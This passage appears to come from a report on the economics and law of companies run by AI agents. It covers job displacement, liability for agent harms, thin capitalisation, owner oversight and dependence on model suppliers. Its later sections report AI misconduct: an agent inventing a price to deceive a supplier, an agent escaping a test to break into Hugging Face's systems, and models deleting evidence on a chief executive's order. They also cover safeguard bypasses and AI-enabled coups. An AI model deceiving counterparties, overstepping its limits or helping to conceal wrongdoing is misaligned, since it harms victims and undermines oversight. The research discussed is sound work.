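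Moving from a declining occupation to a growing one is difficult. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million Americans may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a licence, certificate or other credential. A 50-year-old office clerk might make a good nurse, but she would need several years of training and a way to pay her rent in the meantime.

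An owner with no staff may earn a lot or nothing, because her income depends less on the hours she works than on who else can rent the same agents. If anyone can copy her business in a week, competition will force her to pass most of the savings on to her customers.

### Who trains the fallback

Agents now do the tasks that beginners used to learn from, so Bainbridge's warning about supervisors who have never done the work by hand applies here too. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes how this traps beginners, because entry-level jobs now require experience that those jobs used to provide.

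Employers used to get routine work in return for training a beginner. Suppose a trainee costs £35,000 a year and does work that would otherwise cost £30,000. The net cost of training her is £5,000 a year. If agents can do the same work for £3,000, the net cost rises to £32,000. The firm also risks losing that money, because a competitor that trains nobody can afford to offer her a higher salary once she is trained. Every firm will want experienced people in ten years, but each would prefer that another firm paid to train them.

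Anthropic's hiring shows the same shift. *AI正在打断职场的“晋升天梯”* (洞见新研社, 2026) cites internal company figures from October showing that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires in a year. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Anthropic has grown so quickly that it may still employ more juniors than before. If its technical staff had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, for instance, the number of juniors would have risen from 210 to 280.

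The damage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry needs 100 experienced people to handle exceptions, five of them retire each year, and one beginner in four becomes good enough after ten years. To replace those who retire, the industry must hire 20 beginners a year. If it hires only eight, it will still have enough experienced people for a decade, because those hired earlier are still gaining experience. After that, it gains only two experienced people a year and loses five. Hiring more beginners at that point wouldn't help for another ten years.

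Some companies now give junior staff senior work much earlier. Grainger (2026), in *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*, describes juniors who review AI output and lead projects because agents have taken over their old tasks. Josh Bersin, a human resources analyst, told her that the biggest risk was mistaking the ability to produce an answer for good judgement. A junior may approve a well-written tax memo because she has never seen one lead to an audit.

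AI might also make training faster. An agent can explain each decision, generate thousands of practice cases and answer as many questions as a trainee asks. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, most often into office support and IT support. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack. Agents may also improve enough within ten years that companies need far fewer experts. But a company that relies on that improvement risks having no one to handle rare cases if the last people who can do so retire before its agents learn how.

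### Whether people will be needed in the long run

In the 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo considers what happens if AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to increase. Producing energy might be bottleneck work, and performing in a theatre might be supplementary. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

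Wages then depend on the cost of the computing that could replace a person. If an AI needs $80 of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, she can charge up to $80. If that cost falls to $2, she can charge at most $2. Restrepo concludes that the labour share tends towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. The labour share can fall without pay falling. If total wages stay at $15 trillion while the economy grows from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, the labour share drops from 50% to 5% and workers earn as much as before. But the economy would hardly shrink if they all stopped working, which is the point of Restrepo's title.

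Other economists expect people to remain in demand. David Autor has argued that AI could help more people do work that now requires scarce expertise, for example by helping a nurse with decisions that only a doctor makes today. This depends on the work still requiring a person, because the nurse gains nothing if AI can make the decision and carry it out alone.

Another argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing work even if one is better at everything. While computing power is limited, it makes sense to use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. This is a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but not that the work will pay well, since Restrepo's accountant still has a job but earns only $2 an hour.

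Governments could also create demand for human work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. His plan would give people bargaining power even where private employers didn't need them, but only as long as voters were willing to pay for it.

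The strongest argument against Restrepo's conclusion is that people may want a person to do some things, however well an AI does them. If they always spend a third of their income on care, teaching, live music and meals provided by people, most of that money becomes wages, and the labour share can't fall close to zero. But their preferences could change with the price. Someone who insists on a human nurse at $40 an hour might accept an AI one for 40 cents.

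## Who answers when an agent-run company does harm

An agent that buys, sells and hires for a company will sometimes cause injuries or financial losses. Suppose an agent-run online shop in Europe sells phone chargers. Its purchasing agent switches to a cheaper factory in Asia and overlooks an expired safety certificate. A reviewer approves the order along with 300 others that day, and one of the chargers sets fire to a block of flats. The residents could seek compensation from the shop, its owner, the factory, the reviewer or the model supplier, but not from the agent.

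### Why the agent can't answer for itself

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own property or be sued. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but punishing it wouldn't work because it has no career or savings to protect. A human buyer knows when she places an order that she may lose her job for ignoring an expired certificate. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an agent may take an action even after correctly predicting the harm it will do, because the agent won't bear the consequences.

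If a future AI cared about staying in operation, the threat of a shutdown could deter it. But it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist being switched off, as DeBardeleben notes. For now, the law has to influence the people and companies that choose an agent, give it tools and decide who checks its work.

### The company that uses the agent

In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested applying for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline didn't allow. Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Air Canada replied that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. In February 2024, British Columbia's small claims tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline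 to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

Sookman (2024), discussing *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court applied the same principle, holding an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. Moffatt's case is a weaker guide to AI agents than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, which might have shown reasonable care. Sookman later added that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, the chatbot hadn't been developed using AI.

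California wrote a similar principle into law with AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025) and which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (California Legislature) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

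A company's defence that it could not have foreseen the harm its agent caused gets weaker with every published failure. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After many reports of agents exceeding their instructions, a company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen its own agent doing so.

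English law reaches much the same result, with one important gap. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers only harm that nobody set out to cause. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that a developer or a company using an AI is "highly likely" to be liable for the AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

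The gap concerns vicarious liability, the rule that an employer pays when an employee's carelessness at work injures someone, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the rule can't apply to an AI, because an AI isn't a person. If an employee carelessly orders dangerous goods, a victim only has to prove that the employee was careless. If an agent orders them, the victim may have to prove that someone at the company chose, tested or supervised the agent badly. A company that replaces staff with agents could therefore become harder to sue for negligence.

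The gap doesn't affect duties a company can't delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. If an agent plans warehouse shifts so badly that someone gets hurt, the employer will probably be liable even if it chose the agent carefully.

Lies are another difficulty. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price to get a discount from a supplier. In English law, the victim of an AI's lie can sue for deceit only if the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false statement or was reckless about whether it was true. An agent could therefore lie for a company without anyone committing deceit. The supplier would then probably have to sue for negligent misrepresentation, arguing that the company had presented the agent as speaking for it. An owner who keeps using a model unchanged after reading that it lies to suppliers is closer to being reckless.

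According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement doesn't cover competition law, data protection or how an AI forms a contract, so it doesn't help a company whose agent joins a price cartel or agrees to a bad deal. Highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions remain the hardest cases. Judges will probably consider the statement, but it doesn't bind them, and very few disputes have reached the courts.

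### Owners and managers

Under limited liability, a company's owner normally loses only what she invested if the company can't pay its debts, but she can still be liable for her own carelessness. If the charger shop's founder removed the certificate check herself because it slowed down orders, the residents could try to sue her personally. Someone who sets up every agent in a one-person company is more exposed to such a claim than a shareholder who has never seen the software.

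Directors also have a duty to supervise. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to withdraw it. They add that directors ought to find out about agents that staff use without permission. They draw on established cases about other business risks, such as poor cybersecurity. Courts have yet to settle how much supervision an agent requires.

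### The model supplier

The contract between a company and its model supplier usually determines how they share a loss. A small company has little bargaining power and generally has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Outside contracts, English law is unlikely to hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for a use it couldn't foresee. A developer of software built for one narrow task faces more risk because the uses of that software are easier to foresee.

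The European Union's revised product liability rules go further. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm.

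But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. In the example, the shop would be liable as the importer of a defective charger whether an agent or a person had ordered it. If an agent-run bookkeeping firm cost a client €20,000 in tax penalties, the client would have to rely on contract or negligence. Most of the mistakes described in earlier sections, such as false invoices and broken promises to customers, caused purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent.

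The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but only in countries that have written them into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this, 12 countries had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

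A second EU law, the AI liability directive, would have made it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

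Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the debate also covers harm a model does before it goes on sale. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days without anyone directing each step. DeBardeleben argues that people were still responsible for the conditions it acted under, because OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested such models without adequate safeguards. The case may show how far a developer must go to control its own agents, but it won't settle who pays when a customer's agent does harm.

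### Duties to supervise

Liability rules apply after someone has been harmed, while the EU's AI Act also requires precautions. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer who can't stop an order would lack that authority.

These duties don't apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The oversight duties haven't changed (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).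 Since 2 August 2026, however, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

Even then, most of an agent-run shop's work will stay outside the Act's high-risk rules. They generally don't cover an agent that orders chargers, sets prices or answers complaints, but they do cover one that screens job applicants or evaluates staff.

### Hiring and dismissal by software

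An agent can't be an employer, because it can't make a contract in its own name. The legal employer is the company or person named in the contract, and it answers for unpaid wages, discrimination and unlawful dismissal, no matter who sends the daily instructions. At Andon Market, for example, the legal employer is Andon Labs, not Luna.

European workers have the strongest protection against decisions made by software. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand that a human reconsider them. The UK relaxed its version in 2025, though it kept the right to human review.

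A company can't satisfy the European rule just by having someone click "approve". In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court heard a case about drivers Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that even a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only recommends dismissals.

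The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter still, requiring a human to decide whether to end a person's contract or close their account. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it. It covers companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps, so an agent-run courier firm might have to comply while an agent-run shop would not.

American workers have no general right to a human decision. Most US employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that isn't illegal. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped California employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and it can apply to the software company too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applications, alleging that it discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge let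 him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of acting on their behalf.

The dismissal at Andon Market would be a difficult case under the European rules. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* records it as an AI incident but says people were involved in the final decision. A European court would ask whether those people had considered the evidence and could have refused. Without such people, a company couldn't lawfully make decisions that require human review, so employment law alone would require an agent-run company with employees to keep some people as reviewers.

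### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human decision can also create someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which confusing automation contributed to errors that the public then blamed on the operators.

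In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little to prevent inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez could have braked, so this is an imperfect example of a person taking the blame for a machine's failure. But Uber had assigned her alone to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a job people are known to do badly.

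The charger shop's reviewer had even less control. She had only seconds to review each order and may not have been able to see the certificate. If her contract makes her "responsible for all approvals", the owner can blame her without changing anything that caused the mistake.

One reply is that company liability is enough. Nobody puts an aircraft's autopilot on trial, and the law can make the company pay and leave it to improve its system. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, because the company decides how much authority an agent gets. A company that has to pay for the fire has good reason to give its reviewer more time or add an automatic certificate check, changes the reviewer can't make herself.

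Even if the company is liable, it can still dismiss the reviewer, and a prosecutor can still charge her. Making the company liable also works only if it can pay. DeBardeleben also warns that liability may have an effect only after the first disaster, unless the company responds to the risk by setting limits and checks beforehand. A fairer rule would hold reviewers responsible only if they had enough time and information and could refuse without being punished. To apply it, courts would need records of how many cases a reviewer received and how often she refused.

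### A company too poor to pay

Suppose the charger shop has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm, and has $50,000 in assets. The expected harm is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. But the shop can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $50,000, or $500 a year. Other people bear the remaining $19,500. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

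The shop therefore has little reason to be careful. If an approval step for new suppliers cost $1,000 a year and halved the chance of a fire, it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year but save the shop only $250. The shop wouldn't pay for that step unless it had more than $200,000 to lose.

Small firms have always had this problem, but agents could make it worse. A factory owns machines that a court can seize, while an agent-run company can rent its models, hosting and payment system by the month and pay out its profits as they arrive. An agent-run company is also easy to copy. An owner with ten agent-run shops can put each in its own company, so that if one causes a fire, the money in the other nine can't be used to pay for the damage.

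A New York taxi owner did something similar in the 1960s, with ten companies that each owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court said in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that carrying too little insurance didn't by itself make the owner personally liable. Courts can set aside limited liability if an owner treats the company's money as her own, but they do so reluctantly.

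The table compares ways to make the charger shop face more of the risk. "Expected cost" is what the shop or its owner would pay in an average year without the approval gate.

| Rule | Expected cost | Saved by the approval gate | Worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $500 | $250 | No |
| Minimum capital of $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 | No |
| Owner pays whatever the company can't | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
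| Compulsory insurance, priced by risk | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance, one price for all | $20,000 | $0 | No |

A minimum capital requirement is easy to check but poorly suited to rare disasters. To cover the whole loss, the shop would have to keep $2 million idle, which would exclude almost every small business. A smaller requirement would mostly cover smaller accidents.

Making owners pay gives them a strong reason to be careful, if they have the money. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that when a company has many shareholders, each should pay a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to their holding. If $1.95 million were unpaid, someone who owned 5% would owe $97,500. This rule might discourage people from investing in useful but risky businesses, and it would achieve nothing if the owner were another company without assets.

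Compulsory insurance works best of the four, because it pays victims and can reward precautions. An insurer could charge a lower premium to a company that has approval gates, random audits and a limit on what its agents can spend. A company that can't afford a fair premium is profitable only because other people bear the risk of the harm it might do.

A fair premium is hard to set because insurers have little data on agents, and a new model can make last year's claims a bad guide to next year's. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a shop's ordinary policy may not cover its agents' mistakes.

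Correlated failure makes insurance harder still. If 10,000 shops each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $2 million claim, an insurer will average about 100 claims a year, costing $200 million, and rarely face more than 130. If all the shops use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes a $2 million claim at every shop, the average cost is the same. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $20 billion at once. It would need huge reserves, a limit on how many customers use the same model, or a government guarantee.

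### A company with no people in it

Owner liability requires an owner, but the law professor Shawn Bayern argued in a series of papers starting in 2014 that American law might allow a company without one. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, the legal term for an LLC's owner. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. She transfers money to the company and resigns. The software still isn't a legal person, but the company is, so it can own property, make contracts and sue on the software's instructions.

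Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Failing that, the founder could create two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. The software could trade and build up wealth behind the company's identity. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this, because companies can move easily to another state or country, governments compete to register them, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they create.

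Other lawyers doubt that Bayern's method would work. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that Bayern had misread the LLC laws and that courts were unlikely to accept the result. Many other kinds of company need people in any case. British companies and Delaware corporations, for example, must each have at least one human director. A bank will also want to identify someone before it opens an account, as the advertising platform did with Listen Labs.

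Several US states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, but Bayern's method doesn't require a court to treat an AI as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more relevant because it would also bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An owner could still evade it by paying someone to hold the title and sign whatever the software produced. In England, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has raised the possibility of giving some AI systems a form of legal personality. Victims could then sue the AI itself, but they would collect compensation only if the law also required it to hold money or insurance.

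A person who lends her name to such a company is probably a more realistic danger than a company with no members, because criminals can already use such a person without any new legal theory. LoPucki's point about hidden control applies to both. Hidden control became harder to detect in the US in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their real owners. Britain, by contrast, has been phasing in identity checks for directors and the people who control companies since November 2025.

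Registration could do the same for the agents themselves. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person and provides a way to withdraw the agent's authority. Other companies could then refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Many firms would first have to find out which agents they have. Elsayed and Jones report that nearly all the practitioners they interviewed agreed that a company needs to start with a list of its agents and who owns them.

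Residents of the burnt flats could use a register to find out whom to sue, but that person might not have the money to pay them. A register would be more useful if agents needed proof of insurance to join it, as cars do in many countries. Registering every agent would be excessive, because one company may start and stop thousands in a day and most can do little damage. A government could require registration only for agents that can spend money, sign contracts or manage people. Blycha and colleagues haven't yet tested their system in practice. Criminals would try to stay off the register, so the system would depend on banks and payment companies turning unregistered agents away.

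## Who holds control when a company needs few employees

A public register could identify an agent's owner, but the owner would still decide how to use the agent. In an ordinary company, an owner needs accountants to enter the figures, salespeople to repeat her claims and managers to pass on her orders, and any of them can refuse. With agents, she needs far fewer people to cooperate. But she may have less control than she appears to, because she can't follow everything the agents do and a supplier can withdraw them.

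### Staff who can refuse

Employees who object to an order can refuse it, resign or report it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on AI that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff power doesn't always strengthen oversight, though. When OpenAI's board, whose job was to supervise Sam Altman, dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

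A large staff also makes wrongdoing harder to hide. Suppose everyone who knows about a fraud has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 64% if 50 people know (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 6% if three do. Adding agents doesn't raise the chance in the same way, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice.

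Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI that could do those jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper warns about AI that obeys a single leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. On a much smaller scale, the owner of an online shop could use obedient agents to hide that a product is dangerous.

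In a simulation, most agents obeyed even an order to delete an injured employee's requests for help. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm and told them to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the authorities, and was bleeding in the basement and asking for help. The chief executive told each agent to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

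The agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. They refused but did nothing more in 39, and tried to get help in 16. The results varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 deleted the evidence every time, GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time, and neither of the two Claude models deleted anything. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The scenario is also melodramatic enough that some agents may have suspected a test.

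Unlike Rivasseau's study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared machines with people in the same position. It found that machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Ordinary business pressure can also lead agents to break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing chatbots. Managers' demands, financial incentives and pressure from employees each caused large failures to comply with regulations, even when the agent's instructions included the rule. Stating the penalty could make compliance worse, because the agent could then calculate that breaking the rule was worth it.

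People are not a reliable check either. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 of them. An employee may keep quiet because she needs her salary, a pressure that an agent doesn't face. If a supplier trains a model to refuse improper orders reliably, the model will refuse them in every company that uses it.

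O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should build agents that are loyal to their owner only within the law. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its owner and it expects to get away with it. A henchman would still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. An agent's good record on minor rules is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse an order to conceal a fraud.

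An AI currently cannot break the law, because the law places duties on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties without legal rights. In high-stakes settings, above all government, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. They are unsure whether to require this elsewhere, so the rule might not cover an ordinary shop.

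Even a perfectly law-abiding agent would do only part of what employees do to keep a company in check. Google's drone contract was legal, so law-abiding agents would have carried on with the work. They might also refuse to take part in a crime but not report it. Owners and regulators could let agents report crimes, but false alarms would be a problem. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend, tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team while it mistakenly believed it had a body. If agents at a million companies each raised one false alarm a year, the authorities would receive about 2,700 a day.

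### An owner who can't follow the work

Even an honest owner has to make sure that her agents do what she wants. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It arises when a principal, such as an owner, delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may not share her aims. The usual remedies work differently when the agent is software.

| Remedy | With an employee | With an AI agent |
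|---|---|---|
| Pay linked to results | She earns more when the owner does | It has no use for money |
| Dismissal | She risks losing her income | The owner can switch it off, but a new copy will behave the same way |
| Reputation | Future employers may hear about her conduct | The supplier may lose customers, but the agent loses nothing |
| Monitoring | It is expensive, and much of her work leaves no record | Software can log every action and rerun old cases |
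| Limits on authority | She can often find a way round them | Software can block an action outright |

Pay, dismissal and reputation control an employee only if she cares about her own future. Suppose a supplier offers a buyer a £1,000 bribe. If she has a 10% chance of being caught, and losing her job would cost her £20,000, the expected cost of accepting is £2,000, so she has good reason to refuse. An agent has no job to lose and no use for a bribe, but a supplier may be able to influence it for free with a persuasive email, much as Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into discounts.

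Control should therefore depend more on monitoring, and software makes it much easier to collect records. But somebody still has to understand them. If a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, an owner who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours to review a single day's decisions. She will read a summary instead, probably one written by an agent.

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An owner who approves every plan because she can't judge any of them has only formal authority. Real authority passes to her AI agents if they have more information than she does and are right often enough that she stops checking, even if they don't seek power.

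Shareholders in large companies are already in much the same position. They don't follow daily operations, but they can replace the directors, hire auditors or sell their shares. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people in a society could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but that people also routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and goals. An owner doesn't need to understand every invoice as long as she can find a serious problem, change how the agents work, and keep trading if she has to switch them off.

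An owner's control over the agents depends heavily on how much it would cost her to switch them off. Suppose her company makes £200,000 profit a year and she suspects that the agents are overcharging customers by £20,000. If hiring and training replacements would take three months, a shutdown would cost her £50,000 in lost profit, so she will probably leave the agents running. If she has a tested backup that can take over within a week, a shutdown would cost her about £4,000, and the managers or contractors who set the agents up would have reason to believe her if she threatened one.

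DeBardeleben recommends "engineered heterogeneity", meaning the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one that approves and audits it. An owner could hire an outside accountant who uses a different model and reads the bank records instead of the agents' summary. She may be tempted to cancel these audits because they cost money every month and usually find nothing.

### Depending on a model supplier

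A company run by AI agents can lose its whole workforce in an evening. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes on 12 June to fix the flaw or withdraw its models. A letter then arrived just after 5 pm, requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5.

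Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 pm. They were still unavailable six days later. The government eventually lifted the restriction, according to DeBardeleben. Fable returned worldwide, while Mythos was at first available only to approved American organisations.

Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in its four days on the market, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order against an established model would do far more damage. A European company would be especially exposed because it could lose its agents without warning, through an American decision it had no vote on.

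An earlier dispute affected all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When it and the Pentagon couldn't agree, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. A contractor run by Claude agents would have had to replace them all or give up its Pentagon work.

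Suppliers also have their own reasons to cut off a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic also sells its own coding agent, which competes with products from companies that buy its models. An employee who leaves to start a rival business can't take all her colleagues with her, whereas a supplier can withdraw the model that all of a company's agents run on.

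How much a supplier can raise its price depends on how much it would cost the customer to switch. Suppose a company spends £500,000 a year on its agents and checks 3,000 decisions before trusting a new model with each type of work. At six minutes per decision and £30 an hour, checking costs £9,000 per type of work, or £180,000 for 20 types. If a rival offers an equally good model at the old price, the current supplier can charge up to 36% more for one year, or 12% more for three, before switching saves the company money. A company that regularly tests a second model has already paid much of the switching cost, so it can bargain harder.

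Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a company less dependent on its AI supplier, because the supplier can't withdraw a copy the company already has. The best of them come from China and are some months behind the best closed models. That hardly matters for routine bookkeeping, but a company may lose too much business from even a short lag if the best negotiating agent wins most of the contracts in its market.

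A company that runs its own model is also responsible for the hardware, security and updates. It can pay a hosting company to handle them and switch hosts if the price rises. But governments can restrict the use of foreign models, so a company that chooses a Chinese model may depend on Beijing as well as Washington.

A company that leaves its supplier can also lose a check on its owner. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents on commercial tasks that tempted them to use copyrighted material. When users told them to disregard the law, open-weight models chose such material much more often, while proprietary models were harder to sway. In the fictional *Looking back from 2041*, small companies sell less capable but unrestricted AI to firms that want it for dishonest work. However, a supplier with enough power to stop a dishonest owner could also use that power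 to harm honest ones.

### Who owns the companies

A competitive market for models wouldn't prevent a few people from owning most of the companies that use them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explore this in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which assumes that AI and robots can eventually do all work. Nearly all income would then go to people who own capital, such as shares, machines or land.

The essay measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

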